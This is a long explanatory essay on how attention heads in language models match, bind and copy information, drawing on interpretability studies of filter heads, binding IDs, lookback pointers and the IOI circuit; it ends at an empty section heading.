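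The model computes its activations at "banana" before it reads the color, so they are identical in the two prompts, and each head could copy the same information from that position in both. The prompts differ in which heads attend to "banana", which depends on how well the color matches the noun. If we froze a concordance head's attention pattern from the yellow prompt and changed the color to red, the head would still mark the property as plausible.

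Kamath and colleagues tested the match by steering the query side of these heads in the yellow prompt, weakening a feature for yellow and adding one for red. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", and the discordance heads attended more. Even moderate steering changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

Scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head could also change the answer, and scaling several had a stronger effect. Turning "No" into "Yes" with concordance heads took more steering than turning "Yes" into "No" with discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one discordance head can be enough to reject it. A person can likewise reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from the size of the answer alone.

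The same heads help to check sums. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". The heads attend from "23" to the second number. On the query side, the relevant features are for numbers separated by an interval of 5. These match "5" in the concordance heads and "6" in the discordance heads. Again, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model works out the sum and then compares it with 23. They call their account of these heads preliminary and don't know how many kinds of relation the heads can check.

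Heads that check for agreement can also miss errors. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models whether worked solutions to short word problems were valid. They found "consistency heads" that attend strongly between matching digits in the result of a sum and in the final answer. If a solution says that 5 + 8 = 13 but concludes that Jane has 16 apples, the second digits differ and the attention between them is low.

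If a solution says that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane has 16 apples, the digits match and the heads don't signal an error. On pairs of solutions, one with this repeated error and one without, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only about 12% correctly, compared with about 60% when only one of the two numbers was wrong. Replacing the output of six consistency heads with their output from a solution with only one wrong number made the model much better at detecting the repeated error.

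All the models could work out 5 + 8 when they had to produce the result themselves, but a probe could read the correct sum only in the later layers, after the consistency heads had acted. When Bertolazzi and colleagues added an activation from layer 22 of Qwen to layer 1 at the next digit, accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81%. So the heads in these models test for themselves whether two numbers agree, before any verdict on the sum is available. They do not test whether either number is right.

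### Finding the city that doesn't belong

Luger and colleagues also describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends to things that do not belong together. They noticed it when the head attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for playing for. They then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed all were in one country, though one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. They call this same-set suppression.

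This result alone doesn't show that the head makes the comparison. After several French cities, an earlier layer might detect that Madrid is out of place and mark it before the model reaches "France". So Luger and colleagues also took queries from phrases that named only a country and keys from separate sentences that named only a city. They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, then compared queries with keys using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

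A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of foreign cities. These sentences contained no list, so no earlier layer could have marked a city as the odd one out. The difference comes from how the head's weights relate countries to cities.

The head gives the foreign city more attention by lowering the scores of the other cities. Suppose that, in a list of five, each of the country's own cities gets a score of −2 and the foreign city gets 0. If the head attends only to these five, the foreign city receives about 65% of the attention and each of the others about 9%. The foreign city gets most of the attention even though nothing about it matches the country, because the softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1 and the other cities have lower scores.

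In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17. The head's query and key matrices make this similarity negative. The head therefore uses information from earlier layers about where cities are, but produces a result that the original similarity alone would not.

These sentences contain no question, so this head doesn't copy an answer in them either. They show only where the head attends. Luger and colleagues say that same-set suppression explains only part of what the head does with places. Many of the head's examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit that explanation, and some are not about places.

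In one initially confusing example, a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", which has no connection with either country. This fits because an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used 51 other African countries instead, the median attention was 0.27. The match depended on what the earlier head had written at "a", not on the word itself.

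### Is a match only a lookup?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still say that the heads only look things up. By the time a filter head acts, earlier layers have classified the peach as a fruit, and the query already specifies a fruit. The dot product then measures whether the two descriptions overlap. On this view, the understanding is in the descriptions, and the head does no more than a search engine that finds a page containing the right word.

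Several results support part of this objection. Filter heads work better when a prompt leads the model to recall the relevant facts first, and they barely help with rhymes. A head can't match on a property that neither vector contains, so the head that attended to "a" could do so only because another head had put information about Zambia there.

But the score is $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_j$, so what counts as a match depends on the weights the head has learned. The score would measure the overlap between the original vectors only if $W_{QK}$ were the identity matrix or a multiple of it. The same-set suppression head, for example, gives low scores to cities that resemble the country in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, so the two groups can score the same pair of descriptions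 in opposite ways.

Lee and colleagues' artificial task shows this most directly. The selector and the right candidate shared hidden codes, but separate random matrices encoded them in each, so the encoding did not make the selector resemble the right candidate more than the wrong ones. The head had to learn query and key matrices that aligned the two encodings, and no earlier layer could have done this.

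The word "lookup" also covers two situations. If a flag on "Peach" already indicates that it satisfies the question, the head looks up an existing result. If the question comes after the list, there is no such result to find. One can still call the match a lookup, in the sense that a database looks up every product costing less than ten pounds, but the database has to test each price to do so. Calling the match a lookup in this sense doesn't deny that the head tests a condition. Nor is the match too simple to be a test, since the construction by Huben and Morris shows that a softmax over two positions can do what an MLP neuron does.

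The objection is strongest when a relation involves more than two things. A single match compares one query position with one key position, but "18+5=23" relates three numbers at three positions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the activations at "23" already contain a feature for numbers separated by 5, so the concordance head only has to check whether the remaining number is 5, which is much easier than checking the whole sum. Most of the arithmetic happened before the match, but it still depended on attention, because some earlier head must have brought information about the 18 to the position of the 23.

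## What do binding signals tell the head, and what is left for it to do?

Filter heads can pick "Peach" out of a list because a peach is a fruit in any text. But to complete "The apple is in box A, the pen is in box B. Box B contains the", a model has to use the link between the pen and box B, which is specific to this text.

To copy the right object, a head needs information about which object is in which box. Representing this information is known as the binding problem. In "The pen is in box A, the apple is in box B. Box B contains the", the right answer is "apple". Swapping "pen" and "apple" changes the right answer to "pen", although the objects, the boxes and the ending stay the same. If the head's query encoded only that an object comes next, and its keys only that a word is an object, it would score the two words equally in both versions.

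Word order makes the problem harder. The model computes its vector at "pen" before it reads "box B", so that vector can't encode that the pen is in B. A head at the final "the" therefore can't just search for an object marked "in box B".

### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models attach matching tags, called binding IDs, to items that belong together. In the box sentence, "apple" and "A" would both get tag 0, and "pen" and "B" would both get tag 1. Each tag is a vector added to the vector for the item itself:

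$$\Gamma_{\text{object}}(o,k) = f_{\text{object}}(o) + b_{\text{object}}(k), \qquad \Gamma_{\text{box}}(x,k) = f_{\text{box}}(x) + b_{\text{box}}(k).$$

Here $k$ is the number of the pair. To answer a question about box B, the model retrieves the object whose tag has the same number as B's. The tag doesn't depend on what the items are, so the model can tag "pen" with "pair 1" before it processes the name of the box that follows.

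Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b with short texts that say, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and then ask which city one of them lives in. They estimated the difference between the two countries' tags by averaging over 500 samples, then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second. This should swap the tags without changing the countries. In the box sentence, the same edit to the objects would make the model answer "apple" when asked about box B.

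The table gives the model's accuracy, judged by the original text and corrected for any general preference for one answer over another.

| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the people | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers because the pairs matched again. Adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

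The tags follow the order in which the pairs appear, but they differ from the model's ordinary position information. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position encoding so that the two countries appeared to swap places, the answers hardly changed. The tags also carry over between tasks. In a version with three pairs, tags estimated from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing.

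### Two fetches

Feng and Steinhardt only speculated that attention heads compare the tags. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced how a model uses such information and found a pattern they call a lookback. The model places one copy of a reference, the address, next to content it may use later, and another copy, the pointer, where it will use that content. A head then matches the pointer in its query with the address in its key and fetches the content.

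Applied to the box sentence, the process would have four steps:

1. At the "B" in the opening sentence, the model stores a tag for the box, "second box", and a tag for the object it has just read, "second object".
2. At the question, it passes "second box" from the new "B" to the final "the".
3. A head at "the" matches "second box" with the same tag at the earlier "B" and fetches "second object".
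4. A later head matches "second object" with the same tag at "pen" and fetches the word itself.

The head in step 3 fetches only another pointer. The word "pen" doesn't reach the end of the sentence until step 4.

Prakash and colleagues tested this order of events in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes hers contains. A second story reversed the order of the characters and used other drinks, so the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They took the state at the final position of the second story and inserted it into the first story, one layer at a time.

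Patching after layer 56 changed "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so the final position evidently held the drink itself by then. But patching anywhere between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is not the right answer to either story. The patched state must have held something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was processing. So the model first determined which drink to fetch, then fetched it somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

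### Three kinds of pointer

With two drinks, the pointer only has to distinguish first from second. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that order alone becomes unreliable. They identified three signals, which an extended box sentence can illustrate. Suppose the model is reading

"The apple is in box A, the pen is in box B, the key is in box C, the cup is in box D. Box D contains the"

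and an experimenter replaces the state at the final "the" with one from

"The apple is in box B, the key is in box A, the pen is in box C, the cup is in box D. Box A contains the".

The answer then depends on what the inserted state contains:

| Signal | What it refers to | Answer | Identifies the object without the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | "pen" | No |
| Lexical | Whatever is in box A | "apple" | No |
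| Reflexive | The key, wherever it is | "key" | Yes |

If the inserted state had no effect, the model would still answer "cup".

In Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, the positional signal alone controlled the answer near the start and end of a list of 20. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many other answers came from nearby groups. The other two signals were more precise. The model relied mainly on the lexical signal when the answer came last in its group, and it relied on the reflexive signal when the answer came first, as in the box sentence. There, the model reads "pen" before it reads the box, so it can't store information about the box at "pen".

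Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\!\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals refer to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively. The positional term is a bell curve that spreads over neighbouring groups, while the other two terms each add to only one group. After a softmax, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own probabilities, where 1 means identical. The positional term alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. When the answer came first in its group, dropping the reflexive term reduced the score from 0.95 to 0.69, while dropping the lexical term barely changed it.

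To test whether the reflexive signal is just the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in states whose answer did not occur in the text the model was reading. If the state already held the answer in a form the output could use, the model should have given the absent word. It did not do so when patched at the last layer before retrieval. It did when patched one layer later, so the model was not just suppressing words missing from the text. The signal therefore identifies the answer, but the model still needs a matching word in the text to retrieve.

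They found similar patterns in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on ten tasks.

### Binding inside the query and key

Those experiments patched the whole state at the final position, so they don't show whether one head combines the signals or different heads use different ones. Lee and colleagues looked inside the heads of Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, using 3,000 prompts that each put nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them. They selected nine heads that attended to the right box with at least 30% accuracy.

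Their method of comparing matching and non-matching keys found separate directions for order and object identity. Order usually took up two or three dimensions of a head's query-key space, and identity nine or ten. They then swapped the right box's key with a wrong box's key in only these dimensions. Swapping either set moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random dimensions had a negligible effect.

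Because the attention score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also divide it into parts:

$$s_{ij} = s_{ij}^{\text{order}} + s_{ij}^{\text{identity}} + s_{ij}^{\text{rest}}.$$

In one example broken down this way, the order part wrongly favoured one box and the identity part favoured another. The head adds the parts before the softmax, so one signal can outweigh a mistake in the other. The example also had a remainder that neither signal explained.

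### The place and the content

If a pointer specifies only a position, changing what is at that position should change the answer. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at a country with those of the country in the same position in another text, and the model answered with the new country's capital. In the box sentence, the same edit would put "cup" where "pen" was, and a pointer to the second object would then lead to "cup".

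Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested the division with a task where the contents move. Suppose the box sentence continues "Swap the contents of box A and box B" before the question, so that box B now contains the apple. In the Gemma and Llama models they studied, the evidence suggested that the objects keep their original tags and that the model changes the pointer when it reaches the question, rather than updating its record of both boxes as soon as it reads about the swap. The object's name came directly from its first mention in the text.

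They then patched only the attention patterns, not the values, of a group of heads in Gemma-2-9B that reads binding information and passes it to the heads that retrieve the object. This transferred the choice of place but almost none of the content. When the inserted patterns came from a prompt whose answer was in a different place, the object at that place in the original prompt gained 6.79 logits. In a control where the other prompt differed only in its objects, that prompt's object gained only 0.26 logits.

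A pointer can also select a context rather than a place in a list. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They found a subspace of at most four dimensions that controlled which colour the model gave for the cup. Subspaces trained on one type of context, such as someone's belief, also worked on others, such as the past. Steele and colleagues call this signal a router and distinguish it from the "value slot" that holds the colour. Random subspaces worked much less well, but the researchers trained theirs to switch the answer, so it is less direct evidence of what the model normally does than a patch of an existing state.

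The words around the source also matter. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 100 well-known names in five short prompts, such as one that stated the name on a badge and then asked for it. They removed chosen attention connections by setting their weights to zero after the softmax, which left the head's other weights unchanged.

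When they stopped the final position from attending to the name, nearly every answer was a wrong name or no name. The surrounding words could still attend to the name, but evidently had not stored it. They then let the final position attend to the name but not the surrounding words. Almost half the answers used a different form of the right name, such as "George" for "Orwell". For two of the prompts, the model often gave a wrong name or none. In one case, it picked "Mouse" from a list that included "Nobel".

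In those two prompts, the final position's attention to the name had dropped sharply in the later layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention, almost every answer referred to the right person again. They concluded that context words generally help by guiding attention to the name, not by storing it. But an accurate and specific description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", sometimes held enough information to recover the name, while "a human" did not.

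In the other three prompts, attention to the name hardly changed, yet the model still often gave the name in a different form, so the context must do more than guide attention. Because each prompt contained only one person's name, the study tests how a model finds and copies a name but not how it binds the name to something else.

Feng and Steinhardt found an exception to the separation between pointer and content in a multiple-choice task where tulu-13b had to label film reviews with a letter, given options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". The model stored each letter together with its meaning at the end of the option's text. Copying the activations there from a prompt with the letters swapped was almost enough to reverse the answers, although the tokens at those positions were identical in both prompts. An earlier head must have moved the letter there before the model processed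 the review, so part of the fetching was already done.

### Where to look and where not to look

The position signal in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit also steers attention without supplying the answer, but it marks a position to avoid. With two candidates, marking the one to avoid has the same effect as marking the one to choose, because only the gap between their scores matters.

If ten candidates have otherwise equal scores, a signal that raises one score by 5 gives that candidate about 94% of the attention. A signal that lowers one score by 5 leaves about 11% for each of the other nine. Singling out one of ten equally likely candidates provides $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits of information, while ruling one out provides $\log_2(10/9) \approx 0.15$ bits.

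Inhibiting one name is therefore enough when a sentence has only two, but a model that has to find the pen among twenty objects needs a pointer to it or has to inhibit all the others. A pointer to "the second object" also leaves the head less to decide than a signal to avoid the first. The head must still find the object with that tag, but it needs no other information to choose among the candidates.

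### Is following a pointer a computing step?

The argument that the head only moves information is that the difficult part is over by the time it acts. When a program calculates that it needs the second entry in a list and then reads that entry, the calculation comes before the reading. Similarly, in Oh and Demberg's task, swapping the boxes changes the answer, but the last head still finds the object that matches its query and copies it. The model accounts for the swap earlier, when it makes the pointer. The argument is strongest for a reflexive pointer, which identifies the pen before the head attends to anything.

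The best reply is that nothing in a transformer connects a pointer directly to its token, so the head has to compare its query with every key, and the result depends on all the scores. A memory chip also has to do work to find the right entry. It uses an address decoder made of logic gates, which Piccinini counts as computing components. When the pointer is positional or lexical, neither the pointer nor the list identifies the pen by itself, so the head also meets the information criterion that a head copying the previous token fails.

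In the two-box sentence, the head receives a clear pointer to "the second object" and only has to match it. That match counts as computation by the information criterion, but this doesn't mean the head worked out that box B is the second box. In a list of twenty, the head may have more to do, because the positional signal can spread over several neighbouring objects and the other signals can favour different ones. If these signals meet in the same head, as the order and identity signals did in Lee and colleagues' experiments, the choice isn't settled until the head adds their scores and the softmax compares the totals.

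The argument that the head only moves information also assumes that the model produced the pointer by some means other than matching a query with a key. In the lookback that Prakash and colleagues describe, the tag for the answer reaches the final position because an earlier head matched the question with the story and fetched the tag. If matching a query with a key only moves information, then the step that produced the pointer only moved information too.

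## Can choosing and copying be separated by experiment?

If choosing a token and copying it are different jobs, an experiment should be able to change one without changing the other. Wang and colleagues did something like this in GPT-2 small. When they altered the output of the S-inhibition heads, the name movers copied "John" instead of "Mary". Other researchers have since looked for the same split in partially trained models, in a second task and inside individual heads. They have also found heads that pick the right option on questions the model gets wrong.

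### Copying comes first in training

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) follows the IOI task through the training of three Pythia models, using saved copies that the models' developers released from many points in training. At the start, each model prefers the right name about half the time. Accuracy then drops before it climbs. In Pythia-160M, it falls to 0.317 after 2,000 training steps, then rises to nearly 1. Meanwhile, the model's predictions of ordinary text keep improving. Accuracy also fell below one half in nine other training runs of the same model, which used different random seeds, data orders or starting weights.

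So for a while the model gives "John", the repeated name, a higher probability than the right name. The difference is small. At the low point, the repeated name has a probability of 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts the model's top prediction is neither name.

A head that copies without choosing well would produce this error. Suppose a head attends equally to the three name tokens in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and adds 4 to a name's logit per unit of attention. "John" gets two thirds of the attention and gains 2.67 logits, while "Mary" gains 1.33. The head copies correctly, but the wrong name leads because it occurs twice. Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the model gives a name an extra boost when its two mentions match, but two mentions together raised the name's logit by less than the sum of their separate effects.

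To find the heads responsible, they looked for those whose replacement improved the model's answers at the low point, and found 21 among the 144 heads in Pythia-160M. They then replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. On new names and templates, the logit difference rose by 0.80 in Pythia-160M, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model.

That result shows that the heads do harm. To test whether they also copy, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the heads' value vectors at the first "John" with those from a sentence that had a different name there. They left the text and the second "John" unchanged. In Pythia-160M, the logit of the repeated name fell by 2.03 and that of the inserted name rose by 2.26. The changes in the two larger models were smaller but in the same directions. These heads therefore copy whichever name they read, even at a stage when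 the model usually ranks the wrong name higher.

### Writing against the wrong name

By the end of training, one head in each model contributes the most to the preference for the right name. In Pythia-160M it is head 8.9, which Dahiya and Blondin identified in the finished model and then traced backwards through training. In the table, a negative projection means that the head's output points towards a lower logit for "John".

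| Training step | Attention from the final "to" to the second "John" | Projection of the output on "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.59 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.22 |

A head could suppress "John" by steering the copying heads' attention away from the name, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small, or by lowering the name's logit directly without changing their attention. The measurements show that head 8.9 attends to "John" and lowers its logit directly, much like the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of whatever token they attend to.

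Whether head 8.9 also redirects attention is an open question. Replacing its output in the finished model cut the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, but Dahiya and Blondin did not separate the head's direct effect on the logits from any effect through heads in the three later layers.

In their appendix on routing, Dahiya and Blondin instead test whether the way the copying heads divide their attention between the two subject positions protects the model from copying the wrong name. They took the heads' attention patterns from a matched sentence and made a second version in which the two positions shared the same total attention equally. The two versions' scores differed by less than 0.02 in all seven comparisons, which covered all three model sizes. In six of the seven, the small difference went against the idea that the heads' own division gives extra protection. They conclude that they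 don't need a separate routing correction to explain the early errors, but they don't claim that the two versions are equivalent.

This comparison can't rule out the kind of redirection found in GPT-2 small. It holds the total attention on the two subject positions fixed, so it would miss a shift of attention from "John" to "Mary".

### Moving a finished head into a young model

Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the suppressing head's late growth matters by copying its final query, key, value and output weights into the same head at the low point. They left the rest of the young model unchanged.

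| Model | Accuracy at the low point | Accuracy after the transplant | Share of the final improvement in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.317 | 0.687 | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.293 | 0.893 | 68% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.363 | 0.810 | 41% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together gave −5%, 11% and 6%. In Pythia-160M, multiplying the young head's output by 16 raised accuracy only to 0.363. The head put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John", so its output contained little information about that token to amplify, and the head had to learn to do something new.

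The same order appears in other training runs. In two versions of GPT-2 small that a Stanford project trained independently, replacing the head that would later become the suppressing head had almost no effect at step 1,500. At the end of training, replacing it lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one version and 1.51 in the other.

These results show that copying can work while the model still prefers the wrong name. They don't divide the heads neatly into those that choose and those that copy, because the suppressing head selects the repeated name and then writes it with a minus sign. Its attention also depends on what earlier layers compute about repetition. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the first MLP layer with its output from a sentence without a repeated name, the head's attention to the second "John" fell from 0.93 to 0.68.

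The transplant can't separate the head's matching from its writing either, since it moved all four weight matrices together. Moving only the query and key matrices would be a more direct test.

### The same movers in another task

A fully trained model offers a cleaner comparison if it uses the same copying heads for two tasks that require different choices. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found such a case in GPT-2 medium, which they describe in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. One task was IOI, and the other was answering questions about coloured objects. A typical prompt for the second task gives a solved example with other objects, then describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil.

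GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours in the question, but only 49.6% of its answers were right. It evidently could copy the right kind of word but often selected the wrong one.

The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 heads that mattered most in each, including the most important mover heads. They differed mainly in which heads controlled where the mover heads attended. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the mover heads' attention away from one of the names. In the colour task, other heads attend to the question and pass on which object it asks about. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random guessing among the three colours would give. The same block on randomly chosen heads had no effect.

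The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one. Merullo and colleagues therefore set the attention patterns of three inhibition heads by hand, putting half of each head's attention on each of the two wrong colours. They did the same to a "negative mover", a head that lowers the logit of any token it attends to.

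| Heads with attention set by hand | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The full intervention corrected most of the errors and introduced no new ones. After the change to the inhibition heads, the movers attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. One of the inhibition heads also affects the logits directly, but too little to explain the gain. The negative mover is in layer 19, after most of the movers, so it can't change where those movers attend and must lower the wrong colours' logits itself, as head 8.9 does with "John" in Pythia-160M.

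GPT-2 medium can therefore reach a better answer either by redirecting attention or by writing against the alternatives. The inhibition result is more useful here because inhibition changes which token the movers select without changing their value or output matrices. The same movers also respond to an "avoid this" signal in a task where the model normally relies on a "find this" signal.

But Merullo and colleagues used the right answers to decide where the four heads should attend. The jump to 93.7% shows what the rest of the model can do with a correct signal, but not that GPT-2 medium could produce that signal itself. They suspect that information about which object the question asks for arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use, since the heads that fetch it are in layers close to the inhibition heads.

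### Matching a rhyme, copying a line break

Choosing and copying can also be separated within a single head. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that behaves like an induction head for rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", this head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. It then makes another line break more likely.

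The largest part of the match pairs a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. In an ordinary induction head, the corresponding features would be "the current token is X" and "the token after X". The largest part of the copying works as it would in an ordinary induction head, with a feature for a line break at the source leading to a feature for predicting a line break. Luger and colleagues conclude that the head differs from an ordinary induction head only in its QK circuit.

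They found other induction heads that match words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". If these heads also copy in the ordinary way, the same simple copying method can work with many ways of choosing a token, and a description of what such a head copies would leave out nearly everything that distinguishes it from other heads.

The evidence for identical copying is thin, though. It comes from comparing the largest terms in one worked example with what an ordinary induction head does in general. Luger and colleagues did not swap one head's OV circuit for another's. They also looked at one pair of tokens at a time, which they acknowledge would hide anything that depends on competition between possible sources.

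### When the choice and the content change together

The token-copying and concept-copying heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* are a less clear case because the two groups attend to different places. For example, Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to repeat the word, the token-copying heads attend to "window" and the concept-copying heads attend to "ane", where the model has read the whole word.

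The groups also have different functions. When the researchers disabled the top concept-copying heads, the model became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and opposites, but it could still copy nonsense. Disabling the top token-copying heads ruined its ability to copy nonsense and left translation largely intact. With 32 of those heads disabled, the model tended to paraphrase a sentence it should have repeated exactly. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

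The researchers moved the outputs of the concept-copying heads from a prompt that translates a Spanish word into Italian to one that translates a Japanese word into Chinese. The model then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese, so the heads had carried the word's meaning but not the output language. Moving the outputs of a different group, called function vector heads, changed the output language but not the meaning.

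The heads that do these two kinds of copying differ both in where they attend and in what they carry, unlike the rhyme head and an ordinary induction head. These differences may not be independent. The model has usually put together the meaning of a multi-token word by the word's last token, so even two heads with identical OV circuits would pick up different information at "window" and at "ane". The two groups also overlap somewhat. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has one of the highest scores for copying single tokens, but it also attends to the ends of words.

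Algebraically, a head's choice of position and the content it copies can vary separately. Training may still change both together, because choosing a position is only useful if that position holds something the head can use.

### A head that picks the right option when the model doesn't

In multiple-choice questions, researchers can compare the option a head selects with the model's final answer. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) did this in *Listening to the Wise Few* for 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each option, they calculated a query-key score, which is the dot product of a head's query at the end of the prompt and its key at the line break after that option. They treated the option with the highest score as the head's answer.

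For each set of questions, they chose the head that was most accurate on 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. They gave the models no solved examples. The table compares the chosen head with the model's own answers.

| Model | Questions | Model's answer | Head's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3-8B | HellaSwag (best ending for a text) | 33.5% | 60.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1-70B | HaluDialogue (best reply in a conversation) | 18.9% | 68.7% |
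| LLaMA 3.1-8B | CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| LLaMA 3-8B | MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 60.3% | 61.0% |
| LLaMA 3-70B | MMLU | 75.3% | 74.5% |

Tulchinskii and colleagues report their largest gains on HellaSwag (27.4 points) and HaluDialogue (49.8 points). On MMLU, the head was often little better than the model, and sometimes slightly worse.

The model's own answers also depend on these heads. When Tulchinskii and colleagues set the outputs of all the heads with above-chance scores to zero in LLaMA 3.1-8B, accuracy fell to nearly random. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads. Most of the best heads were in the middle layers, and they think later layers sometimes override a correct choice.

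The query-key score isn't quite the head's actual choice, because it leaves out the position encoding that these models add to queries and keys. But the head's real attention weights gave a similar result in a test of LLaMA 3.1-8B on HellaSwag:

| Way of reading the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 38.8% |
| Highest attention weight in the chosen head | 59.5% |
| Model's answer, corrected for its preference for certain letters | 63.0% |
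| Highest query-key score | 63.4% |

The corrected answers come from PriDe, a method that estimates how much a model favours each letter regardless of the question and adjusts the output to compensate. PriDe uses only the output and recovers almost as many right answers as the query-key score does. So in this case the information about the right option reached the end of the model, but a preference for particular letters hid it. Giving the model five solved examples had much the same effect, raising its own accuracy to 63.6%.

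These results show that one head's choice can differ from the model's answer, but they don't separate choosing from copying. A head that attends to the right option may also copy it correctly, and other components may then outweigh it.

A high score also doesn't show how the head identified the right option. The head might match the question with the options, or it might use marks like those Wong and colleagues later found in two other models. Those marks were at the line breaks after the options, which is where Tulchinskii and colleagues took their keys from.

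### Separable does not mean elsewhere

In Pythia, swapping the value vectors changes which name the heads support, though the text they choose from stays the same. In GPT-2 medium, a new signal changes where the mover heads attend without changing how they copy. These results could be read as showing that the choosing happens somewhere else and that the head only copies.

Calling the head a copier because its OV circuit copies describes only half of it, since $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the head just as much as $W_O$ and $W_V$ do. Earlier layers give the rhyme head descriptions of the sound of "gleam" and of the line break after "dream", but as far as the attribution shows, the two are first combined in the head's own attention score.

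The case that the choice is made outside the mover heads is stronger in GPT-2 medium, where the experimenters picked which colours to avoid and the mover heads' attention shifted away from them. Even there, the mover heads had to compare the altered query with the keys at the colour words before their attention could change.

Even if an experiment can separate choosing from copying, that doesn't prove the head computes. Some heads always copy the previous token. An experimenter could change either the attention or the values of such a head without changing the other, even though the head doesn't use the text to choose which token to copy.

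## What can "the decision" mean in a circuit of many parts?

GPT-2 small's choice of "Mary" passes through several groups of heads before the name movers write the answer. Someone who asks which of these heads makes the decision could mean at least five different things, and each needs its own experiment:

| Meaning of "the decision" | How to find it |
|---|---|
| The earliest place from which a probe can read the answer | Train probes at every position and layer |
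| Any place where changing an activation changes the answer | Patch each place in turn |
| The component with the largest direct effect on the logits | Measure what each component adds to the logits itself |
| The point after which new evidence no longer changes the answer | Replace the evidence at later and later points |
| The step at which several candidates become one | Track how attention or probability is spread over the candidates |

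### What each experiment finds

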